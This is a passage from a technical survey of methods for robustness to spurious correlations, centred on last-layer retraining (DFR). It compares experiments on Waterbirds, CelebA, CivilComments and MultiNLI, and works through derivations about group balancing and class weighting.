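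CelebA is a better test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the feature extractor on data without minority groups, then fitted a new last layer on a balanced sample of the full training set, including the examples they had removed. The table compares this with the DFR variant described earlier, which draws its balanced sample from the same training set but trains the feature extractor on all of it.

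| Benchmark | ERM, no minority examples | Same model after refit | Refit when the extractor had seen the minority examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| CelebA | 21.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 |
| CivilComments | 8.4 | 66.5 | 58.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 |

On CelebA, a network trained without any blond men reached 89.0% after the refit. ImageNet features without any training on CelebA reached only 73.1%, so ERM must have learned a good deal about hair colour from the other three groups. Hair colour was useful in training because gender alone cannot separate blond women from other women.

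Holding back the minority examples improved the refit on three of the four benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is because, once a feature extractor has fitted the minority training examples, their embeddings differ from those of new examples in the same group, so a layer fitted on those embeddings is less accurate on new examples.

### How bird and background combine in the score

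To find out why a model could do so badly on ordinary images and so well on birds alone, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the scores that one trained model gave to three versions of each test image: the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The score for the full picture was close to the sum of the other two:

$$s(\text{bird on background})\;\approx\;s(\text{bird alone})+s(\text{background alone})$$

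They call this logit additivity, a logit being the score for a class before the network converts it into a probability.

As an invented example, suppose a positive score means "waterbird", a certain duck adds 2 to the score, and a forest background subtracts 3. The duck in the forest scores −1, so the model gets it wrong. On plain grey the same duck scores +2, and the model gets it right. If a new last layer reduces the forest's contribution to −0.5, the duck in the forest scores +1.5, which is also right. The rule $2c+2.94a$ in the two-feature example above has the same structure, because its core term was sound but the spurious term outweighed it.

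The finding comes from a single dataset whose images are composites, so the bird and the background are independent by design. It also shows only that the weighted sum of the embedding used by the original last layer splits neatly into two parts, and other weighted sums might not. Text is less likely to split this way. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) point out in *Complexity Matters* that removing a negation word from a sentence can change its meaning, so the spurious feature in MultiNLI is not fully separate from the core feature.

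### An easy cue next to a hard one

In Waterbirds, neither feature is much harder to learn than the other. The Dominoes datasets make the contest less even by stacking two small images on top of each other. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and is very easy to classify. The bottom half determines the class, and comes from one of three sources:

- a handwritten 7 or 9 (MNIST-MNIST)
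- a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion)
- a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (MNIST-CIFAR)

Kirichenko and colleagues made the top half match the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a small ResNet-20 on each version from random weights, so pretraining could not have helped.

At 100% correlation, the networks classified entirely by the top half and had a WGA of 0% on ordinary test images. Blacking out the top half is an imperfect test because an empty square looks more like a 1 than a 0 and may still push the prediction towards one class, so Kirichenko and colleagues also decoded the class from the embeddings. At 95% and 99% correlation, decoded WGA on all three datasets nearly matched the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the bottom half alone.

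Decoding can overstate what a network has learned, however, because features that distinguish a 0 from a 1 may also help to distinguish a coat from a dress. As a control, the researchers trained a network on only the top half, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom half. Although the network's initial training did not include the core feature, it classified 92.5% of the 7s and 9s and 92.1% of the coats and dresses correctly. It classified only 61.4% of the cars and trucks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

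At 95% and 99% correlation, the networks trained on both halves beat this control on every dataset, so they had learned something about the core feature. At 100%, results varied by dataset. On MNIST-MNIST, decoded accuracy was about 99%, well above the control. On MNIST-Fashion, it was high but no better than the control, so it is not evidence that the network learned about coats and dresses. On MNIST-CIFAR, it was also about the same as the control, so the embedding was of little use for telling cars from trucks.

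In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used ColorMNIST, which has five classes, each a pair of digits, and five colours as the spurious feature. They trained a small convolutional network on versions where 80% to 100% of the training images in each class had that class's own colour, then refitted the last layer on digits coloured at random. The table shows WGA in per cent over three runs.

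| Training images in the colour of their class | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After the refit | 93.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

The same network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%. The refit comes within three points of that for correlations up to 95%, but falls 14 to 17 points short at the two strongest. Still, changing only the last layer can raise a model's WGA from zero to 77.3%, which is remarkable. Without a control like the one for Dominoes, though, it is hard to know how much of the 77.3% comes from learning about digit shapes and how much any convolutional network's features would provide.

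### Do these results contradict earlier work?

Two papers from 2020 had reported that neural networks can ignore core features. One of them, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed on Dominoes images that a network may rely completely on the simplest feature, even when a more complex one predicts the class just as well. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested only 100% correlation and measured only accuracy on ordinary images. The refit experiments reproduce their result, with a WGA of 0%. That result shows that the network did not use the core feature but leaves open whether the embedding contained it, which the refit experiments also measure. On MNIST-CIFAR at 100% correlation, the embedding apparently contained very little of the core feature.

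*What Shapes Feature Representations?*, by Hermann and Lampinen, conflicts more directly with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen also decoded features from embeddings and varied the strength of the correlation, and found that the network failed to represent a predictive feature on some synthetic datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues introduce their own findings as "contrary to recent findings", but in their detailed discussion they accept that one can construct data on which training suppresses core features, and claim only that this does not happen in many practical problems. The remaining disagreement is about how common such cases are, and synthetic datasets cannot settle that.

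### How a spurious feature slows the learning of a core feature

Qiu and colleagues studied how the two kinds of feature develop during training. Their main datasets consist of strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the class through a fixed rule, and a separate set determines a spurious feature, usually through a simpler rule. The class and the spurious feature agree in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. One rule they use is parity, the product of all the values in the set, which becomes much harder to learn as the set grows.

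Their analysis explains why a strong correlation slows the learning of the core feature without necessarily preventing it. Suppose that the network has fully learned the spurious feature and nothing else. The best score it can then give is $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ in favour of the class that the spurious feature indicates, which for $\lambda=0.95$ is the $\log 19\approx 2.94$ of the earlier example. With this score, the network gives the wrong class a probability of $1-\lambda$ on majority examples and $\lambda$ on minority examples. Under the logistic loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to that probability. Multiplying by each group's share of the data gives

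$$\underbrace{\lambda\,(1-\lambda)}_{\text{majority}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{(1-\lambda)\,\lambda}_{\text{minority}}$$

The two are equal. From this point on, the rest of the network trains as though the groups were balanced, only more slowly. The total is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, whereas without a correlation ($\lambda=\tfrac12$) it would be $\tfrac12$. The gradient that teaches the core feature is therefore smaller by a factor of

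$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

This is 0.19 at a correlation of 95%, 0.04 at 99%, and zero at 100%. The Dominoes results fit this pattern, since the networks learned the core feature at 95% and 99% but not reliably at 100%. The calculation assumes that the network learns the spurious feature completely before it starts on the core feature, but Qiu and colleagues found that the two phases often overlap.

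In the experiments, the network learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler. The strength of the correlation had little effect on this delay below about 80%. Given unlimited new data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the correlation was 99%. With a fixed training set, the delay often led to lower final accuracy.

They also measured how the refit changes the weights. In a small network trained on the parity data, some neurons responded mainly to the core positions and others mainly to the spurious ones. After ordinary training, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 on the core neurons and 0.97 on the spurious ones. After a refit on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01, so the new layer hardly used the spurious neurons, though they were still there. This is the most direct evidence that the refit works as its inventors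 supposed.

Qiu and colleagues report a similar separation in image networks. On Waterbirds, 135 of the 2,048 numbers in the embedding had large weights in a layer refitted to predict the bird, 72 had large weights in a layer refitted to predict the background, and six were in both sets. This overlap is consistent with the two features using different parts of the embedding, but it does not show that training actively keeps them apart, because two random selections of the same sizes would share about five numbers.

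In the same work, the refit recovered only part of the loss on two harder tasks. In a harder version of Dominoes, the network must tell cats from dogs, and the spurious half shows a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a handwritten digit. With 95% correlation, the ERM model got about 69% of group-balanced test images right. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised this to about 78%, but a network trained on balanced data from the start reached 85%. (The paper reports these results as correlations of 0.375, 0.55 and 0.70, where correlation is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.) On a difficult task with the artificial strings, the corresponding figures were 78%, 81% and 88%. In both cases, about half or more of the gap remained after the refit, so ERM does not learn core features almost as well as training on balanced data for every pair of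 features.

### Where group DRO's advantage comes from

If ERM already learns good enough features, methods that train the whole network for robustness should gain little from learning better ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by training networks with ERM and with group DRO, then refitting the last layer of both in the same way. They tested group DRO both at the end of training and with early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the highest validation WGA. Each cell shows WGA before and after the refit, and the CivilComments scores use four groups.

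| Benchmark | ERM | Group DRO, early stopping | Group DRO, end of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 → 91.1 | 90.7 → 89.9 | 68.5 → 88.2 |
| CelebA | 44.0 → 89.4 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 66.3 → 90.4 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 → 78.8 | 80.4 → 77.3 | 70.6 → 80.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 → 72.6 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 70.1 → 71.8 |

(The main text of the paper gives the first row's ERM and early-stopped scores as 68.8 and 90.6 before the refit, and 91.1 and 90.0 after it.)

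Group DRO leads ERM by almost 22 points on Waterbirds before the refit, but ERM is about one point ahead afterwards. If group DRO's embedding had contained much more information about the bird than ERM's, the new layer should have been able to use it, and group DRO should have stayed ahead. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that most of group DRO's advantage comes from better weights in the last layer. The refit hardly changes the best group DRO models because their last layer is already close to the best one for their features.

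The last column supports the same explanation. Without early stopping, group DRO's WGA on Waterbirds fell to 68.5%, but refitting the last layer raised it back to 88.2%. The embedding kept most of its information about the bird while the last layer came to rely more on the background.

Waterbirds is a weak test for this comparison because so much of the information comes from pretraining. The other benchmarks are more convincing, and on CelebA group DRO keeps a lead of 1.7 points after the refit. The refit also does not always find the best layer, since it lowered the best group DRO score on CivilComments by three points. The scores after the refit are therefore closer to a lower limit on what the features allow, and differences of a point or two between methods mean little. The results also do not rule out a training method that learns much better features than ERM, which Izmailov and colleagues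 leave as an open question.

### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network makes much more difference. Izmailov and colleagues used ERM to train 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA. WGA after the refit rose roughly linearly with the base model's average accuracy on data with the same group proportions as the training set. This relation held on every image dataset they tried except one of chest X-rays.

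WGA before the refit predicted performance after it less well than average accuracy did. On Waterbirds, many models had a WGA of about 20% before the refit, regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest WGA before the refit, at 51%, but ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average accuracy (96.2% against 95.45%). The models with the highest average accuracy there also did best after the refit. Average accuracy is convenient to use because measuring it takes no group labels. These results don't show that higher average accuracy causes better performance after the refit, because the better models also tended to have more pretraining data.

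The best scores came from ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet and then trained further on the standard one. Its WGA on Waterbirds was 88.9% after ERM alone and 97.2% after the refit, and its WGA on CelebA was 92.2% after the refit. Both refit scores are about four points higher than DFR's with a ResNet-50. Other researchers had suggested that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are more robust to spurious correlations than convolutional networks. Izmailov and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two families once they took average accuracy into account.

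They compare four language networks on MultiNLI: two versions of BERT and two of its successor, DeBERTa. The last column shows the results of refitting the last layer of a pretrained network that had not been trained on MultiNLI.

| Network | Average accuracy | WGA | WGA after refit | WGA after refit, no training on MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-Base | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 37.4 |
| BERT-Large | 84.6 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 34.4 |
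| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 58.5 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 61.8 |

DeBERTa-Base without a refit beats BERT-Base with one by more than six points. The table is also the clearest evidence that ERM can learn core features during training on the task itself. For BERT-Base, training on the skewed MultiNLI data raised WGA after the refit from 37.4% to 73.8%. Training on Waterbirds produced no comparable gain.

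Whether a network is pretrained matters more than how it is pretrained. Among ResNet-50 networks, ordinary pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs gave the best features, and three methods that learn from the same photographs without labels came close. Networks that started from random weights did worse, especially on Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues found on Dominoes that pretraining also made networks less sensitive to how simple the spurious feature was and how strongly it correlated with the class. In the 2026 tests by Zaazou and Thomas described earlier, which used embeddings from CLIP, a more recent network, DFR beat an ordinary linear classifier on the same embeddings by about 30 points, so the embeddings contained the information about the bird and the ordinary classifier had weighted it badly.

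### Regularisation and training time

Strong regularisation during the main training run mostly affects the last layer. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that training with no weight decay gave the lowest WGA before the refit, about five points below the best setting, but the highest WGA after it. This may help explain why group DRO needs strong weight decay while DFR does well with ordinary settings. Too much weight decay does damage the features, however. On MultiNLI, a moderate amount changed WGA after the refit from 73.8% to 74.6%, but ten times as much reduced it to 39.9%.

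Data augmentation usually had a small effect. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each image, gave the best features on every image dataset, though training without augmentation usually gave features that were almost as good. Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle of the image in grey, made the features worse on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, so the network learns more about the background. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. The background could be decoded with a WGA of 91.8% after Random Erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the second figure.

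Five passes through the training data were enough to reach nearly the best WGA after the refit on all of their datasets. Further ERM training did not change this WGA, even where it lowered the base model's WGA.

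## How much group-labelled data is needed, and of what kind?

If the embedding already contains the core feature, the data used to fit the new layer limits how good it can be. DFR fits the layer on only a few hundred to a few thousand examples, but when a group is rare, annotators may have to check many others to find enough examples of it.

### Examples used and examples checked

On CelebA, a balanced draw uses 728 images, and the 182 blond men in it come from a pool of 19,867 images. An annotator who records the gender of every person in the pool therefore labels about 27 images for each one used.

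Class labels, which ERM already requires, reduce this work because the annotator only has to look for blond men among the 3,056 blond people. People who are not blond divide almost evenly between men and women, so checking about 370 of them yields 182 of each, which brings the total to about 3,430 labels. In general, finding $k$ examples of a group that makes up a share $q$ of its class takes about $k/q$ labels. The table applies this rule to the validation counts given earlier, with $k$ set to the size of the smallest group.

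| Benchmark | Validation examples | Examples in one balanced draw | Labels needed, working class by class | Labels per example used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 532 | 530 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 728 | 3,430 | 4.7 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 45,180 | 8,444 | 10,700 | 1.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 3,678 | 52,300 | 14.2 |

DFR averages over ten draws of the balanced set, which would require some extra labels for the common groups, but examples from those groups are easy to find. Even so, the number of labels for CelebA is much smaller than the 162,770 that group DRO requires.

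The Waterbirds figure is misleadingly low, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. In the training set, only 5% of waterbirds are on land and 5% of landbirds are on water. Finding 133 of each at those rates would mean checking about 2,640 waterbirds and 2,660 landbirds. That makes about 5,300 labels, more than the number of images in the training set.

The MultiNLI figure, by contrast, overstates the cost of labelling. The spurious feature is the presence of one of four words, so a short program can label all 82,462 pairs without manual annotation. The cost of group labels therefore depends on the type of spurious feature as well as on how rare the minority groups are.

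Measuring worst-group accuracy (WGA) also takes group labels. Half of the CelebA validation set, when used for tuning, contains about 91 blond men, so a measured accuracy of 88% on that group has a standard error of 3.4 points. The test set has 180 blond men, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points at the same accuracy. Testing whether the refit worked therefore requires about as many minority examples as the refit itself.

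### What imperfect balance costs

Since minority examples are expensive, it matters how much accuracy is lost when the reweighting set contains too few of them. The two-feature example from earlier gives a first answer. There, balanced data removed all weight from the spurious feature $a$. Suppose instead that $a$ equals the class in a share $p$ of the reweighting set. With plenty of data, the refitted rule predicts class +1 whenever

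$$2c+\log\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)a>0$$

At $p=0.8$ the weight on $a$ is $\log 4\approx 1.39$. A minority example of class +1 has $a=-1$, so the rule gets it right if $c>0.69$. Since $c=1+Z$, that means $Z>-0.31$, which has a probability of 62.1%. For any $p$, the accuracy on the minority is

$$\Phi\!\left(1-\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

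| Minority share of the reweighting set | Weight on $a$ | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% (as in training) | 2.94 | 31.8% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 46.1% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 62.1% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 71.8% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 78.7% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Raising the minority share of the reweighting set from 5% to 20% adds 30 of the 52 points that full balance would add. The first minority examples help most, since going from 5% to 10% adds 14 points, while going from 40% to 50% adds only five. A reweighting set with the same proportions as the training set adds nothing, because refitting on it produces the same rule.

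### Experiments with fewer minority examples

LaBonte and colleagues tested this on the four benchmarks by removing examples of the worst groups from a balanced reweighting set. They identified the worst groups from the ERM model's accuracy, and where the model did about equally badly on two groups, they reduced both. They replaced each removed example with one of the same class from the group where the correlation holds, so the total and the class balance stayed the same. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 people from each of the four groups. With 25% of the worst-group data kept, it had 23 blond men, 161 blond women, and still 92 men and 92 women who were not blond.

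The table gives WGA in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM, no refit | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

In LaBonte and colleagues' detailed results, the first 25% of worst-group data brings, on average, 56% of the total gain over ERM. They write that it brings 67%, but the average reaches that level only with 37.5% of the data.

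The average is also not very informative, because the four benchmarks differ so much. On MultiNLI the gain is 0.9 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, so percentages of it mean little. On CivilComments nearly all of the gain remains when almost no worst-group examples are left, so it must come from something else, most likely the balance between toxic and non-toxic comments. That leaves CelebA, where the first 25% brought 77% of the gain, and Waterbirds, where it brought 7%.

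In the CelebA column, WGA rises steeply and then levels off, as in the two-feature example. Retraining with 23 blond men raised WGA from 44.1% to 78.2%, though part of that gain probably comes from class balance, since ERM trained on data in which 85% of the people are not blond. With 92 blond men, WGA was 88.7%, about what Kirichenko and colleagues got with 182. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a few hundred balanced images seem to be enough in some cases.

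Refitting the last layer can lower worst-group accuracy if the reweighting set has no worst-group examples. The Waterbirds held-out set is so small that its most reduced versions contained no worst-group images. In those versions, the background predicted the class perfectly, so they were more skewed than the training set, and refitting on them lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.4% to 53.5%.

Hill and colleagues later varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the ERM training set and the held-out set, using 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, while keeping the size of each set constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the plain ERM models on the data that the refit would have used. Refitting clearly improved WGA only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it lowered WGA when the held-out set was less balanced. A refit at a given ratio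 performed close to an ERM model trained at that ratio throughout, and across the ratios the correlation between the two was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. This agrees with the two-feature example, in which the refit learns the weight that best fits its own data.

Both experiments kept the total number of examples fixed, so neither separates the effect of the number of minority examples from that of their share. In another test, LaBonte and colleagues reduced the number of group labels to as little as 1% of the held-out data, or six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They report that DFR lost more accuracy with so few labels than their own method, SELF, which uses group labels only to choose its settings.

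DFR had little chance of doing well there. If the 99 CelebA images are a random sample, there is a 40% chance that they include no blond men. An annotator who can label only 99 images would do better to choose them from those already labelled blond, since about six would then show men. Six is still very few for fitting 2,048 weights, but the ablation above suggests that even a handful can help if the classes are balanced.

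### Why the examples should be new to the network

A practitioner who has group labels on the training set could refit the layer on a balanced subset of it, without collecting new data. The table compares the WGA of this variant, from the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues described earlier, with that of standard DFR and of a refit on training data whose minority groups were excluded from the base model's training.

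| Benchmark | Refit on training data, all seen by the base model | Refit on training data, minority groups unseen | Refit on validation data | Smallest group, training | Smallest group, validation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 90.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 56 | 133 |
| CelebA | 80.7 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 1,387 | 182 |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 58.0 | 66.5 | 70.1 | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 71.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 1,521 | 613 |

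On CelebA, refitting the last layer on held-out data scored 7.6 points higher than refitting it on the training data, even though the held-out set had only 182 blond men, the hardest group, and the training set had 1,387. Kirichenko and colleagues also tuned the refit on training data more extensively, searching over weights for the two classes as well as the strength of the penalty.

The result from the base model trained without minority groups makes it unlikely that the validation images were better for some other reason. Its refit draws on the same 1,387 blond men as the first column and differs only in that the feature extractor had not trained on them. WGA rose by 8.3 points, even though the extractor had learned from slightly less data. The problem was therefore using the same examples to train the extractor and refit the last layer, rather than the examples themselves.

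This fits the earlier explanation that the embeddings of minority examples used in training differ from those of new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds embeddings along their two main directions of variation, and the minority groups lay in different places in the training and test data. The minority groups' positions matched those in the test data when the plot used held-out examples instead of training examples, or when the base model had not seen the minority groups.

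Waterbirds is the exception. Hiding the minority examples from the base model made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy there, although the paper's caption says it improved on every dataset. The validation data's advantage on Waterbirds may come from having 133 images in the smallest group instead of 56.

LaBonte and colleagues found a similar pattern when they balanced the classes instead of the groups. Refitting the last layer on data already used for training changed worst-group accuracy by less than two points on every benchmark. Refitting on a held-out part of the training set raised it from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI. They describe the held-out figures as the best of four ways of splitting the data, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

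The CelebA result of Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that someone who cannot collect more data but knows the groups in the training set could keep the minority examples out of the main training run and use them to retrain the last layer. This only works if the network can learn the core feature from the other groups, as it did on CelebA.

### Subsampling, resampling and weighting

Subsampling the larger groups gives every group the same influence on the new layer. So does drawing from every group equally often (resampling) or multiplying each example's loss by a factor that is larger for rarer groups (weighting). Resampling and weighting are the same on average, since drawing an example ten times as often has the same expected effect as multiplying its loss by ten. With unlimited data, all three methods would give the same layer.

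When data are limited, each method has a drawback. Drawing a single balanced subsample from CelebA's validation set discards 96% of the images. Resampling and weighting keep those images but rely heavily on the few minority examples. Each of the 182 blond men has to count 47 times to match the 8,535 women who are not blond. The last layer may then learn the peculiarities of those 182 men instead of what blond men have in common, unless a regularization penalty prevents it.

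This may be why resampling did so badly on CelebA in the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues described earlier. LaBonte and colleagues compared resampling and subsampling using the same penalty and base models, and found much smaller differences.

| Balancing the groups by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Resampling | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |
| Subsampling | 91.6 | 88.1 | 79.2 | 68.3 |

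Subsampling was about one point better on CelebA and one to three points worse elsewhere, with standard deviations of one to two points. It used a single fixed subset, without the averaging over ten draws that makes up for some of the discarded data. The choice between the two seems to matter much less than Kirichenko and colleagues thought, provided the layer has a suitable penalty.

Weighting has a further weakness when a linear layer can classify its whole reweighting set correctly, which is likely when there are more features than examples. Without a penalty, gradient descent on the logistic loss then moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. This boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights, so the weights lose their effect as training continues. Subsampling avoids this problem because removing examples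 can change which ones are nearest to the boundary.

However, the new layer may take a very long time to reach the maximum-margin classifier. Hill and colleagues trained it for ten times the usual number of steps, and it still had not got there. Weighting can still have an effect in ordinary use, where training stops early or a penalty keeps the layer's weights small.

### How large the weights should be

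The usual weight for a rare class is the ratio of the class sizes, so if one class is four times as common as the other, each rare example counts four times. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that this weight is too small when the number of features is not small compared with the number of examples. Their theory covers two classes, not groups within classes, but it deals with the same step of refitting a last layer on limited data.

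They assume that the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and that the layer minimises the squared error. Let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of examples in the rarer and the commoner class, $n$ their total, and $d$ the number of features. The theory covers the case where $d$ is smaller than $n$ and both are large. Stromberg and colleagues derive the weight on the rarer class that makes the two error rates equal. Writing $\pi_+=n_+/n$, $\pi_-=n_-/n$ and $\delta=d/n$, it is

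$$\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

This simplifies to

$$\rho=\frac{n_--d/2}{n_+-d/2}$$

The correction amounts to subtracting half the number of features from each class size before taking the ratio. This affects a small class proportionally more than a large one. With 800 examples of one class, 200 of the other and 200 features, the usual weight is 800/200 = 4 and the corrected weight is 700/100 = 7.

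If the rarer class has fewer than $d/2$ examples, no weight can make the error rates equal, and the best choice is the largest possible weight. Otherwise, the weight $\rho$ also gives the lowest error for the worse of the two classes, provided that raising the weight always lowers the rarer class's error and raises the other's. Stromberg and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulations but assume it in their proof.

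Their formulas also show how much the correction helps. Suppose the classes in the 1,000 examples above are as far apart as the core feature made them in the two-feature example. A perfect estimate would then classify 84.1% of each class correctly.

| Method | Accuracy on the rarer class | Accuracy on the commoner class |
|---|---:|---:|
| No weighting | 51.9% | 93.5% |
| Subsampling to 200 of each | 71.8% | 71.8% |
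| Weight 4 (ratio of class sizes) | 73.0% | 81.5% |
| Weight 7 (corrected) | 76.5% | 76.5% |

Subsampling does worst of the three remedies here because it leaves only 400 examples for estimating 200 weights. The corrected weight gains 3.5 points over the usual one. On an easier task, with the class means twice as far apart, the same formulas give results within 0.2 points of each other for the two weights, so the correction matters mainly when the classes overlap a lot. Even the best method stays almost eight points below the 84.1% limit because it has to estimate so many weights from so few examples.

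Stromberg and colleagues also tried the formula on real images. They refitted the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA, which 21% of the people have, and to tell aeroplanes from trucks in a version of CIFAR-10 with 9% aeroplanes. In the formula, they replaced the number of features in the embedding with the number of directions that account for 99% of its variation, which was only three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10. Using the full number of features would have put their smallest samples far outside the range of the theory.

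With 20 CelebA images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, which clearly improved accuracy on the worse class. The corrected weight was also better than the usual one on CIFAR-10, though a sample of 20 images contained only one or two aeroplanes and the results were noisy. The best weight grew as the sample shrank, as the theory predicts. But the 99% threshold is a rule of thumb, and a different one would give a different weight.

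It is unclear how far this applies to DFR. Subsampling by group makes the groups equal in size, so there are no weights to correct, and the L1 penalty already reduces the number of features used. The theory is more relevant to someone who keeps all the data and weights the groups, because it suggests that weights based only on group size will favour the majority.

### Whether equal groups are best

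As noted earlier, equal group sizes do not always give the highest WGA. To see why, let $L_g(w)$ be the average loss of group $g$ when the new layer has weights $w$. A more general refit would minimise

$$\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} q_g\,L_g(w),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} q_g=1$$

and DFR is the case where all the $q_g$ are equal. The logistic loss of a linear layer is convex, and for convex losses a standard result says that the layer with the lowest worst-group loss also minimises this sum for some choice of $q$. In that choice, only the groups with the highest loss have any weight. Equal weights are therefore optimal only if they produce a layer with the same loss in every group. This holds in the two-feature example, where the groups are mirror images of one another. In real data, a hard group may deserve more than an equal share whether it is common or rare. (The argument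 is about loss, but accuracy usually behaves similarly.)

MultiNLI is the benchmark where this seems to matter. When Hill and colleagues raised the ratio of minority to majority examples, WGA on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. To explain the fall, they cite a finding from *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more majority than minority examples. One possible reason is that, once the groups are equal, one of the originally larger groups has the lowest accuracy, such as pairs without a negation word that are neither entailment nor contradiction. Adding more minority examples would then reduce that group's influence.

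In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, refitting on equal groups still gave a higher worst-group accuracy (70.8%) than refitting on data in their natural proportions (64.6%). The best ratio probably lies somewhere between the two. The result also fits Bell and colleagues' earlier finding that giving small groups extra weight did not help the worst group on MultiNLI.

Someone with enough labelled data could also tune the group ratio. But the gain would have to be larger than the error in measuring worst-group accuracy (WGA), which is more than three points on a validation set like CelebA's.

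## Does it suffice to balance the classes?

Making the classes equally common in the reweighting set requires no group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature, only the class labels that a classifier's training data already have. LaBonte and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as class-balanced last-layer retraining. It is the same as their version of DFR, except that it draws equally often from each class instead of each group. They also kept all the training settings fixed, so they needed no group labels for tuning.

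### Results with class labels only

LaBonte and colleagues trained a base model on each benchmark's training set, then refitted its last layer in three ways on half of the validation set. For comparison, the first row of the table shows class-balanced ERM trained on both sets together. The figures are WGA in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
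|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced ERM, no refit | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Refit, natural proportions | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Refit, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Refit, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

On average, the class-balanced refit reached 94% of DFR's WGA, compared with 76% for the refit in natural proportions. Class balancing did as well as group balancing on Waterbirds and almost as well on CivilComments, but it fell 13 points short on CelebA and made no difference on MultiNLI.

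The group counts explain most of this pattern. Take an example of class $y$ with spurious feature $a$, and let $y'$ be the class that the network might confuse it with. Given only the spurious feature, the odds against the right class are

$$\frac{P(y'\mid a)}{P(y\mid a)}\;=\;\underbrace{\frac{P(y')}{P(y)}}_{\text{class sizes}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y')}{P(a\mid y)}}_{\text{spurious feature}}$$

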